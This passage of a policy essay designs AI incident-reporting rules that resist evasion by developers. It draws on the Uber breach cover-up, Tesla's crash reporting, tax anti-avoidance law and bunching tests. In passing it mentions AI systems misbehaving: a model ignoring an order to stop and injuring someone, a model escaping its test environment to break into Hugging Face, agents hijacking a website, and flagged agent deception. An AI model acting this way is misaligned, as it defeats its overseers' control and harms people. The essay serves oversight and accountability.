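A company can also delay the finding by calling the event something else. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied its data. They had taken records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before he learned of the new breach.

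Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

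This was evasion, because the agreements contained a false statement and Sullivan hid the breach from an agency that was asking about Uber's security. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, and that he therefore had no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument in 2025 and upheld his conviction.

A developer could use that argument to avoid the trigger proposed earlier for AI models that enter another organisation's system "without that organisation's permission". It could pay the victim afterwards to sign an agreement describing the intrusion as an authorised security test. The trigger should recognise only permission "given before the access began".

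### Late reports from Tesla

A company has no need to postpone a finding if it never learns the facts. Tesla's late crash reports show how hard it can be to tell whether a company honestly failed to learn them or found it convenient not to.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports, many filed several months or more after the crash. The order in force at the time required reports for most of these crashes within one or five days of notice. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It attributed the timing to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

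The clock runs from notice, so a long gap between a crash and a report doesn't prove a breach. If a car sent no data and nobody complained, Tesla could have learned of the crash months later and still reported it on time. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, dated 10 October 2025, the agency also asked about the sources Tesla had named in its reports, including "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "Internal Data Process Review". For the last of these, NHTSA asked when a Tesla employee first heard about the crash.

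An earlier version of the letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) of 25 September, mentions allegations that Tesla may not have reported some crashes described in consumer claims. In the October letter, NHTSA instead asks what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges a crash that Tesla's own data don't corroborate. Under the definition of notice, an uncorroborated complaint can start the clock, so a company that waits for its data to confirm each complaint starts the clock later than NHTSA does.

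The batch of reports fits Tesla's explanation, since repairing a broken data feed would reveal a backlog all at once. But a company that had deliberately withheld reports might also file them together. Internal messages and records of who opened the crash data, and when, could distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA has published no finding that Tesla delayed the reports on purpose.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced the audit's outcome. Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025 and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), written on 15 January for a different investigation, mentions that Tesla still had an audit response due the next day.

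NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a related investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software and crashes in conditions such as glare that impair a car's cameras. Tesla reported one of the crashes, a fatal one on 28 November 2023, on 27 June 2024. For those 212 days, NHTSA had no report to act on. The day after filing the report, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. Tesla's own analysis later found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified. NHTSA doesn't say when Tesla first had notice of the fatal crash or whether preparing the report prompted the update.

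Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Severe crashes can be among the hardest to detect automatically. In a June 2026 letter, two US senators warned that Tesla's automated system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, as had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The broad definition of notice helps cover these cases, because a police inquiry or a news story also starts the clock. AI developers often have no such outside source of notice. An incident involving a software agent leaves no wreckage, and if the developer has deleted the logs, there may be no evidence to find.

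### Which logs the rules require

The state laws do little to stop a developer from deleting those logs. New York requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But neither New York nor California sets a minimum period for keeping logs of what a model did, so a developer could delete its agents' transcripts every week and justify this as protecting privacy.

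The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, along with the other postponed rules for high-risk systems. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This covers paperwork about known incidents more clearly than the raw logs that would reveal unknown ones.

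Article 73 also protects evidence after a report. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A drafter should extend this rule to logs and apply it from the first allegation, because a company could otherwise delete the evidence before it reports.

### A clock that starts with an allegation

A clause that closes both escapes could read:

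"A developer must send a first notice within 72 hours after it, or anyone working for it, receives information from any source that would describe a reportable incident if true. This deadline applies whether or not the developer has verified the information. The developer must send a fuller report within 15 days of receiving the information, and correct or add to that report within 15 days of learning anything that materially changes it. It must keep logs of its models' actions for two years, and keep all logs connected to a notice until the authority allows it to delete them."

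In the data centre case, the first notice would be due on 6 March and the fuller report on 18 March. The notice could be two sentences long: "A contractor alleges that a model ignored an order to stop, and one person has burns. We are checking our logs." The committee could still meet on 25 March, but the authority wouldn't have to wait for it.

A rule that allows a short first notice also needs to require updates. Otherwise, a company could send two vague sentences and report nothing further. Under the California and New York laws, a developer "may" amend its report but does not have to.

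The words "anyone working for it" stop a company from keeping information with junior staff until a manager is ready to receive it. But they are hard to apply to automatic monitoring. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitoring software flags one in a thousand as possible deception. If every flag counted as information, the developer would owe 1,000 notices a day, nearly all of them for false alarms. But if a flag counted only once an employee had read it, the developer could avoid reporting the worst ones by leaving them unread.

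A compromise is to let the developer dismiss a flag within the 72 hours if an employee examines it and records why it does not describe a reportable incident. Any flag not dismissed by then must go into a notice. This gives the developer some discretion back, and a tired reviewer could dismiss 1,000 flags with the same sentence. But because the dismissals are recorded, the authority can ask for a sample of them. The developer could also make its monitor less sensitive, so it should have to record each change to the settings and the reason for it.

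### What early and wrong reports cost

Some early reports will be wrong, but crash reporting suggests that correcting them adds only modest work. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of their five-day reports on automated driving. It estimates that the updates would take 956 hours a year, about 5% of the total reporting time. However, a report that nobody updates may still contain mistakes. AI incidents are also less uniform than crashes, so a larger share of first notices would need correcting.

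Wrong reports can also mislead readers. After the SEC's rule took effect, some companies disclosed incidents under the heading for material ones before deciding whether they were material. In 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different heading for such cases, so that investors wouldn't mistake a precautionary disclosure for a report of a serious breach. An AI authority could label first notices as unverified and leave them out of its published totals until the fuller report arrives. If the developer withdraws a notice, the authority should keep the notice and the reasons for the withdrawal, because ten withdrawn notices about the same model may be worth asking about.

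Companies will worry that an early notice could be used against them. The Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps. A drafter could add that an honest mistake in a first notice is not a violation if the developer corrects it promptly. Without that protection, lawyers will want to review every sentence, and drafting will take up the 72 hours.

A 72-hour clock makes less sense for harms that only show up in statistics. One rejected applicant's complaint is weak evidence of whether hiring software discriminates, and the authority would learn almost nothing from a notice sent three days later. For such harms, the clock could start when the company has figures that suggest a pattern. The rule would also have to require the company to calculate those figures regularly, because otherwise the company could avoid reporting by never calculating them.

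## Adding an anti-avoidance clause and reasons to report

A well-advised company may still find a way round a carefully chosen trigger, threshold, time window and clock, as British employers did when they switched from shares to fine wine. Tax authorities have dealt with this problem for decades, and they back up their precise rules with general rules against avoidance, duties to disclose avoidance schemes, and powers to amend the rules quickly. Drafters of incident rules can learn from how each of these has worked.

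### General rules against avoidance

An anti-avoidance clause applies a rule to any arrangement that someone made mainly to escape it. David Weisbach, an American law professor, made an influential case for such clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Lawmakers can usually ignore rare cases because treating them wrongly does little harm, but tax advisers who find a rare transaction that the law treats too generously will sell it until it is common. A general anti-avoidance clause lets lawmakers keep the rules simple instead of writing detailed ones for every odd transaction anyone might invent.

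Incident definitions have the same weakness. California's exception for deception evaluations does little harm while such evaluations are rare, but it would do a lot of harm if developers started writing deception into every test plan.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule applies to arrangements made since July 2013. According to guidance from HMRC (2020), the British tax authority, it goes back to a 2011 study that recommended a narrowly focused rule. HMRC must show both that it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and that the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the "double reasonableness" test. HMRC loses if a reasonable person could defend the arrangement, even if most people would not.

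HMRC normally has to ask an advisory panel of independent tax specialists for its opinion before it cancels a tax advantage under the rule. Three members consider whether the result fits the principles behind the law, whether it exploits a shortcoming in it, and whether it depends on contrived steps. A court must take their opinion into account but need not follow it. Since September 2016 the penalty has been up to 60%.

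The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect, and rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion (Goodall, 2017, *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*). Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying people. HMRC had used the panel's opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices to taxpayers, because one opinion can settle hundreds of copies of the same scheme. The panel sided with HMRC in every opinion up to April 2019, but perhaps only because HMRC picked easy cases. Tax Adviser suggested that HMRC may not have used the rule enough.

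The American equivalent is the economic substance test, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010 after courts had applied versions of it for decades. A transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax. If the transaction fails, the taxpayer pays a penalty even if they acted in good faith. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction.

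The penalty was so harsh that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was reluctant to use it. From 2011 until 2022, its examiners needed a senior executive's approval to do so. In 2023, a federal court in Colorado relied on the test to rule against the telecoms company Liberty Global, which had tried to avoid tax on a gain of about $2.4 billion. The company appealed.

Both parts of the American test would work for incident labels. Calling a run an "evaluation" would count only if the label changed how engineers did the work and the company had an engineering reason for using it.

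### How promoters gamed a reporting rule

Since August 2004, promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes in Britain have had to disclose them to HMRC, usually within five days of first marketing them. A scheme must be disclosed if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it has at least one "hallmark", such as a promoter who would want to keep it secret or could charge a premium fee for it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which every user must put on a tax return. This reporting rule is much like those for AI incidents.

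It worked well at first. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* says it helped HMRC initiate 93 changes to tax law and that the larger accountancy firms had become less active in the market. But the report found no evidence that people were using fewer highly contrived schemes.

HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* (2020) gives the figures for each year. Disguised remuneration usually means paying people with "loans" that nobody expects them to repay.

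| Year | All schemes registered | Disguised remuneration schemes disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 607 | 5 |
| 2011–12 | 129 | 26 |
| 2013–14 | 38 | 5 |
| 2014–15 | 9 | 0 |
| 2018–19 | 16 | 0 |

Some of this fall reflects less avoidance. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates that the tax lost to marketed schemes fell from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to about £0.5 billion. But less avoidance doesn't explain the last column, because the number of people using disguised remuneration schemes stayed about the same after 2014.

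In 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand disputed tax before any court had ruled on it, and one of the three grounds for a demand was that the scheme was on the register of disclosed schemes. By that November HMRC had demanded £400 million this way. HMRC believes promoters stopped disclosing schemes because disclosure had become very expensive for their customers. It estimates that about 250 disguised remuneration schemes fell within the scope of a later tax charge, and promoters had disclosed only 113 of them. An AI authority would risk discouraging reports in the same way if every incident report automatically led to a suspension or a fine.

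Promoters also worked on the wording. One hallmark covered "standardised" tax products, meaning those that a promoter could sell to many clients with little change. HMRC's *Strengthening the Tax Avoidance Disclosure Regimes* (2014) describes several ways round it:

- Some promoters made small changes to each client's documents and called the result bespoke.
- Some gave clients a questionnaire, then offered everyone much the same schemes.
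- Some planned to let clients choose from a menu of options, although most would end up with similar arrangements.
- Others relied on an exemption for schemes "substantially the same" as those on sale before August 2006, and argued that theirs used only familiar building blocks.

HMRC proposed to remove the exemption, by then eight years old, and to replace the question about documents with the broader question of whether an informed observer could reasonably conclude that a scheme was an avoidance product aimed at more than one person.

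In July 2026, a tribunal decided that nobody had to disclose a scheme the firm Property118 sold to landlords for moving their rental businesses into companies. The hallmark in the disclosure rules applied if a tax advantage was "the main purpose" of the arrangements, or if people would be unlikely to enter into them without expecting one. The tribunal found that the firm used standard templates, which met another part of the hallmark. But it found that landlords had two main purposes, to obtain a tax relief and to avoid refinancing their mortgages, so tax was *a* main purpose but not *the* main purpose.

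Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026) argues that the tribunal got this wrong, partly because it gave only one paragraph to what people would have done without the tax advantage. Tax Policy Associates has criticised the scheme since 2023, so it is hardly neutral, but that objection seems sound. The decision does not bind other tribunals, but a drafter should still assume that a company will always be able to name a second purpose.

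### "Substantially similar" in the United States

The IRS publishes descriptions of avoidance schemes, known as "listed transactions", and taxpayers must disclose these and anything "substantially similar" to them. In 2002 the US Treasury complained that some taxpayers and promoters were reading that phrase too narrowly in order to avoid disclosure, so it rewrote the definition. A transaction is now substantially similar if a taxpayer expects the same or similar kinds of tax consequences from it, and it either has similar facts or uses the same or a similar strategy. The regulation also requires people to read the phrase broadly, in favour of disclosure, and makes a lawyer's favourable opinion about the tax result irrelevant.

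Britain and America used almost the same words, but similarity to an old scheme was a reason to disclose in America and a reason not to in Britain. Vague wording therefore helped the promoters in Britain.

Congress also made it riskier not to report by giving the IRS more time to act. The IRS normally has three years to challenge a tax return, but if a taxpayer fails to disclose a listed transaction, the IRS can challenge that transaction until at least a year after it receives the information.

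### Power to revise the definition

An authority that can change a definition itself can respond to a new trick without waiting for the legislature. The British hallmarks are in regulations, which ministers can amend more easily than an Act. HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006) describes how the regime grew from employment schemes and certain financial products in 2004 to all of income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax in 2006, and later to taxes on payrolls, homes and inheritance. But an authority can also leave a loophole open when it has the power to close it, as the eight-year-old exemption shows.

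The United States had the opposite problem. The IRS listed transactions quickly by publishing notices without first asking for public comment. In 2022, federal courts began setting aside some of these notices, including one that was 15 years old, because the law required consultation. The IRS then had to issue new regulations to cover some of the same schemes.

British ministers met a similar objection in 2025, when they proposed letting HMRC ban the promotion of a scheme by issuing a notice. HMRC's summary of the responses records the concern that officials would create criminal offences without parliamentary scrutiny. The government agreed to use regulations instead.

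Arnold and Llerena want AI authorities to have a narrow power to refine what companies report. They point out that authorities should be able to narrow the requirements as well as expand them, since some kinds of event will become less worth reporting once everyone understands them. California's SB 53 only requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

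A reasonable compromise would let the authority add a kind of event immediately, but the addition would lapse unless the authority consulted the public and confirmed it.

### Which objections matter for a report

Two objections to anti-avoidance clauses matter much less for incident reporting than for tax. Critics say that the clauses are vague and that people can find out only afterwards that they have broken one. Both objections are serious when the result is a large tax bill and a 60% penalty, but a company that is unsure whether to report an incident can just send a short report.

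This holds only if the penalty for a wrong guess is modest. In 2025 the British government proposed making failure to disclose a scheme a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Many respondents thought the hallmarks were too "fuzzy" for a criminal offence. One compared the change to walking along the edge of a cliff instead of a kerb. The government later dropped the offence, according to the debate in Westminster Brief's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)*.

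Defensive over-reporting is a stronger objection to a reporting duty than to a tax, because a company can send a doubtful report with little effort and the authority has to read it. Tax Adviser's *Draft Finance Bill 2025-26* included a warning that, with a broad criminal offence, advisers would "err on the side of caution". But Britain's disclosure regime never registered more than 607 schemes in a year, and there are far fewer frontier developers than tax advisers. The risk is greater for products with millions of users, where an anti-avoidance clause should cover only patterns or serious harm.

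The most worrying objection for AI is that regulators rarely use anti-avoidance clauses. An authority that receives no report has nothing to apply the clause to. The clause must therefore impose a duty on the developer that applies before the authority invokes it.

In *Criminalising tax avoidance*, Neidle (2025), the founder of Tax Policy Associates, withdrew an earlier proposal to criminalise non-disclosure after talking to officials and lawyers. Neidle argues that complicated rules frighten honest advisers, who worry about making a mistake, but reassure dishonest ones, who can hire a barrister to produce an excuse. A tribunal needed 56 pages to reject the arguments of one promoter, Hyrax, even though Neidle considers them hopeless, and a jury would have found the case much harder. An anti-avoidance clause for AI should therefore be short, and civil fines suit it better than prison.

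### Fines for silence

A fine has to be large enough to deter, and the authority has to be able to collect it. The tribunal in the Hyrax case approved a £1 million penalty, but according to Neidle, HMRC recovered none of it. For years HMRC had to apply to a tribunal for each penalty, which gave promoters time to dissolve their companies. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that HMRC has been able to impose penalties directly since March 2026. The maximum may still be too low. In one of HMRC's examples, a promoter earns about £1 million a month in fees, and Neidle would raise the cap to 150% of fees where that exceeds the current maximum.

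AI authorities should find it easier to collect fines, because a frontier developer can't abandon its data centres and reopen under another name. But the fines are still too small. In the earlier model, only a fine above about $142 million would deter avoidance, given a 10% chance of detection and a 20% chance of losing in court. If an anti-avoidance clause raised the chance of losing to 80%, the necessary fine would fall to about $36 million. If better checks also raised the chance of detection to 50%, it would fall to about $7 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the clause would help a great deal but would not be enough to deter avoidance, even with better checks.

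Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting works. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine industries, cites an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the American drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to. It also describes research by Kesari (2023) on state data breach laws, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general.

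Kesari also found a loophole in some states' laws, which exempted breaches of encrypted data because a thief can't read it without the key. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Making a report less costly

Fines penalize companies that don't report incidents. An authority can also reduce the drawbacks of reporting, and how it should do this depends on what it wants the reports for. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability and found few systems that serve both, because the two aims often require opposite choices. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, but if the agency promises never to punish anyone, it can't hold companies responsible.

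**Confidentiality** reduces the damage that reporting does to a company's reputation. It suits learning better than accountability, but even for learning it has a drawback, because other developers can't learn from a report they never see. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of their internal models, although the federal government may be the body best able to act on that information. An authority could publish the technical lesson without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might still identify it from a description of 1,200 agents and a stolen password.

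**A statement that a report is no admission of fault** is easy for the authority to make but gives the company little protection. act legal compares the European Commission's statement to European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, a victim's lawyer could still use the facts in the report. Only a law that keeps the report out of evidence would prevent that. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if they had such protection. But they may not act as they said, and companies may behave differently from doctors.

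**Limited immunity** goes further. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975, has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it will usually waive the penalty, as long as the violation was not deliberate and the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

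Copying this system is harder than it looks. A similar programme for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will suit AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They suggest that an authority with more than one aim may need more than one system. For frontier AI, that could mean two channels:

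| | Compulsory channel | Voluntary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Accountability and early warning | Learning |
| Events | Everything in the incident definition | Other near misses and flaws |
| Who receives the report | The regulator | A body with no power to punish |
| Names | Known to the regulator | Removed |
| Protection | The report is not evidence of fault | No penalty for honest mistakes |
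| Silence | Fine | No penalty |

A company could game this arrangement by reporting a serious incident through the voluntary channel to gain immunity, so the rule should state that a voluntary report never replaces a mandatory one. Individual employees should also be able to use the voluntary channel, since they may notice things their managers would rather not report.

### A draft clause

The following clause is meant to stand behind a precise incident definition:

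1. "If an event falls outside the definition only because of a step the developer took, the developer must report it if it is reasonable to conclude that avoiding a report was one of the main purposes of that step."
2. "A step includes a choice of label, contract, timing or record-keeping. It does not include a change that made the event less dangerous."
3. "The developer must also report any event substantially similar to one that the authority has described in a notice. Events are substantially similar if they involve a similar danger or a similar failure of safeguards, whatever the developer calls them. A notice lapses after a year unless the authority consults the public and confirms it."
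4. "In a dispute, the developer must show that this clause does not apply. The authority may not fine a developer that reasonably believed no report was due, but a lawyer's opinion alone does not make a belief reasonable."
5. "No report under this rule is an admission of fault, and the authority may not use a truthful report as evidence in order to fine the developer for the incident. The time limit for fining a developer for silence starts when the authority learns of the incident."

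The words **"only because of a step the developer took"** protect companies that do no more than interpret the definition. The hiring-software maker that concluded in good faith that no hiring system was yet "high-risk" took no step to get that result, so paragraph 1 would not apply to it. Paragraph 1 also would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because there is no evidence that OpenAI arranged its test to avoid a report.

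**"Reasonable to conclude"** comes from the British anti-abuse rule. With this wording, a new label that changed nothing about how engineers worked could be enough evidence of avoidance, even without a memo admitting it.

The phrase "one of the main purposes" is in the clause because of the Property118 case. A developer that deletes its logs every week may really want to protect customers' privacy, but the clause still applies if avoiding reports was another main purpose.

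The phrase "less dangerous" in the clause refers to the event, not the paperwork, so companies can still avoid reports by improving safety. A company that replaces one AI purchasing agent with two, each able to spend half as much, has not reduced the danger if both can fail together.

**"Substantially similar"** covers events that nobody arranged or foresaw. After the Hugging Face break-in, a state could have issued a notice describing a model that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's system. Developers would then have had to report later cases, even if the model was different or the test was unrelated to hacking. The phrase comes with a definition because the Treasury had to add a better one after people read the words too narrowly. In the United States, the legislature would need to state expressly that the authority can issue a temporary notice before consulting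 anyone.

The words "the developer must show" put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records. This won't decide every case, since the promoters in the Property118 case had the burden of proof and still won. The sentence about reasonable belief addresses the objection that the clause could unfairly surprise developers. The duty to report still applies, so the authority can demand the report even when it can't impose a fine.

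**"A truthful report"** means that a developer loses the protection if it lies in the report, as Cruise did by leaving out the dragging. The authority can still fine the developer for the incident using logs or testimony it obtained elsewhere, so a developer can't make itself immune by confessing.

**"When the authority learns of the incident"** follows the American rule on undisclosed tax schemes. Because the time limit starts only then, a developer can't escape a fine by keeping quiet until it runs out, as it could under an ordinary limit. An incident from 2027 that the authority learns of in 2035 could still lead to a fine.

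## Checking the reports for signs of gaming

An authority can fine a developer for not reporting an incident only if it finds out about the incident some other way. Its checks can range from rereading the reports it already has to sending investigators into the company. The checks that take less work cover a whole industry but only show where something looks odd.

| Check | Main cost | What it can show | What it can't show |
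|---|---|---|---|
| Look for blank fields and duplicates | A few days of staff time | Careless or incomplete reports | Events that nobody reported |
| Bunching test | An analyst, and records from both sides of a threshold | That cases have probably moved across the threshold | Who moved them, or why |
| Compare with complaints, police records, news and insurance claims | Months of matching | Particular events missing from the reports | Whether the company knew about them |
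| Audit the company's logs | Specialists and legal powers | What happened, who knew and when | Anything the company didn't record |

Employees' tips cost little to receive and can reveal a company's motives, but an authority can't order one when it needs it.

### Reading what has already arrived

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers the first ten months of crash reports for Level 2 systems. Twelve companies had reported 392 crashes but gave the severity of injuries for only 98. One more fatal crash is missing from the severity chart because a field asking about the car's automation was blank. That was probably an oversight, but a company could leave the same field blank so that a crash goes unnoticed. An agency can prevent this by rejecting incomplete forms or counting each company's blank fields.

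The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of crashes. A carmaker and its supplier may both report the same crash, and each may send updates.

### The bunching test

If companies are keeping cases just below a threshold, there should be more cases than expected just below it and fewer just above it. To test for this, an analyst sorts the cases into narrow bands, sets aside the bands nearest the threshold, and uses the rest to estimate how many cases would fall near the threshold if nobody were gaming it.

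In an invented example, robotaxi operators must report every crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage. An agency has obtained their damage estimates for crashes above and below that threshold. It fits a straight line to the crash counts in the seven damage bands outside $901–1,200, then uses the line to calculate the expected number of crashes in every band.

| Estimated damage | Crashes expected | Crashes found | Difference |
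|---|---|---|---|
| $501–600 | 150 | 152 | +2 |
| $601–700 | 140 | 139 | −1 |
| $701–800 | 130 | 131 | +1 |
| $801–900 | 120 | 118 | −2 |
| **$901–1,000** | 110 | 158 | +48 |
| **$1,001–1,100** | 100 | 57 | −43 |
| **$1,101–1,200** | 90 | 85 | −5 |
| $1,201–1,300 | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| $1,301–1,400 | 70 | 69 | −1 |
| $1,401–1,500 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The band just below the threshold has 158 crashes, 48 more than the 110 expected, and the two bands just above it have 48 fewer than the 190 expected. Chance would rarely move a count of 110 by more than about 20, so it is a poor explanation for the excess. Most likely, about a quarter of the crashes expected in the two higher bands ended up below the threshold. The test can't identify which ones, because about 110 of the 158 crashes just below the threshold belong there.

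The pile-up could also have innocent causes:

- People like round numbers, and an estimate of exactly $1,000 doesn't have to be reported.
- A common repair may have a fixed price, such as $960 for a sensor.
- Another law or an insurance policy may use the same $1,000 figure, which gives people a different reason to stay below it.
- Operators may have fitted bumpers that are cheaper to repair.

The agency can check some of these by looking at estimates from before the rule. If the pile-up was already there, the rule didn't cause it. The agency can also compare estimates with final repair bills. If $950 estimates lead to bills above $1,000 much more often than fixed prices or ordinary error would explain, operators are probably guessing low.

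An ordinary reporting rule makes the test harder because companies don't report events below the threshold. The agency then sees only a shortage of events just above the threshold. A lower reporting tier would also give it data on events below the threshold.

The test also misses several kinds of gaming. A company that splits a $1.2 million loss into three losses of $400,000 doesn't create a pile-up just below $1 million. A company that relabels an incident as a test may never estimate its cost.

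Frontier models have too few incidents for these statistical checks. Suppose an authority expects two cases a year just below a threshold and finds four. A count at least that high would happen by chance about one year in seven. The authority would have to expect at least 20 cases in that band to distinguish a pile-up proportionally as large as the one in the table from chance. California's deception category has no numerical threshold for cases to bunch around. With so few reports, officials should read each one closely instead.

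### Comparing reports with outside records

Outside records can reveal events that a company left out. The agency matches crashes in those records with the company's reports by date, place and vehicle, then asks the company about any that appear only in the outside records.

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many crashes operators didn't report, including those on neither list. Suppose operators reported 300 crashes, and insurers have claims for 200 crashes that met the reporting criteria. If 120 crashes appear on both lists, the operators reported 60% of the insurers' crashes. If they reported the same share of all crashes, there were 500 in total, and 200 went unreported. The true number may be higher, because an insurance claim often alerts the operator too, so crashes with claims are more likely to be reported than others.

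The agency will find it hard to tell which claims met the criteria, because insurers and police officers often don't know whether the driving software was on. It may need the car's data to find out. A crash missing from the company's reports doesn't prove a breach, since the company may never have heard of it.

AI incidents leave fewer outside records, but those records have been useful. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI firms' own disclosures. Mission Local reports that in September 2026 Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

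Sometimes a company doesn't know what its own records contain. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the break-in at Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. An authority that hears of a new kind of incident at one developer should therefore ask the others to search their logs for it. Researchers used a more direct outside check to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, by measuring the exhaust themselves.

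### When better records produce more reports

Comparing companies is risky because, as NHTSA has warned, carmakers whose cars send back detailed data hear about more of their crashes than carmakers that rely on owners' complaints.

Suppose two carmakers' cars drive the same number of miles. Company A's cars have 100 crashes and automatically send data about nearly all of them, so the company reports 95. Company B's cars have 200 crashes, but the company relies on owners to report them and hears about only 70. Company B looks safer, although its cars crashed twice as often.

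A company can take weeks to learn of a fatal crash involving its own system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes federal investigators' findings on two such crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later when the investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that data collection to transmit crash information.

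This shows that a company can know a lot about how its system performs but very little about who got hurt, though it doesn't show that Ford was trying to avoid reports. Consumer Reports wants to make carmakers responsible for identifying crashes if they have the technical ability to receive data from their cars or monitor them. That would help, but a maker could then build cars that send less data. A minimum standard for what every car must record and transmit would remove that option.

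Until then, the fairest comparisons use crashes that every company is likely to hear about, such as fatal crashes that police investigate. An agency can also compare one company's reports over time, provided it knows when the company changed how it collects data.

### How Tesla counts its crashes

Even when a company has good data, its counting rules can distort its crash rate. Suppose Tesla's cars and the average American car were equally safe, and each had one air-bag crash and three tow-away crashes per million miles. Comparing Tesla's air-bag crashes with the average car's tow-away crashes would make Tesla look three times as safe. If Tesla also left out a fifth of its crashes by using a shorter time window, it would look almost four times as safe.

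These numbers are invented, but Tesla has made both choices. In July 2025 its chief financial officer said that a car using "Full Self-Driving" was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, published by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had compared its own air-bag crashes with federal figures for tow-away crashes. The federal data also included air-bag crashes, so Tesla could have compared like with like. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and got a figure of about three times instead of ten.

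Even three probably overstates the software's safety. Tesla's cars were 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, and newer cars of every make have more safety features. Drivers use the software mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can turn it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla's five-second window also leaves out crashes that NHTSA's 30-second window would include.

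Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. It had already changed its method in November 2025, when it removed the older Autopilot system from the figures, and its claim fell to seven times safer. It kept the air-bag comparison, and if that still inflates the result threefold, the corrected figure would be a little over two times safer. Tesla does disclose that poor connectivity or damaged equipment can keep crashes out of its data.

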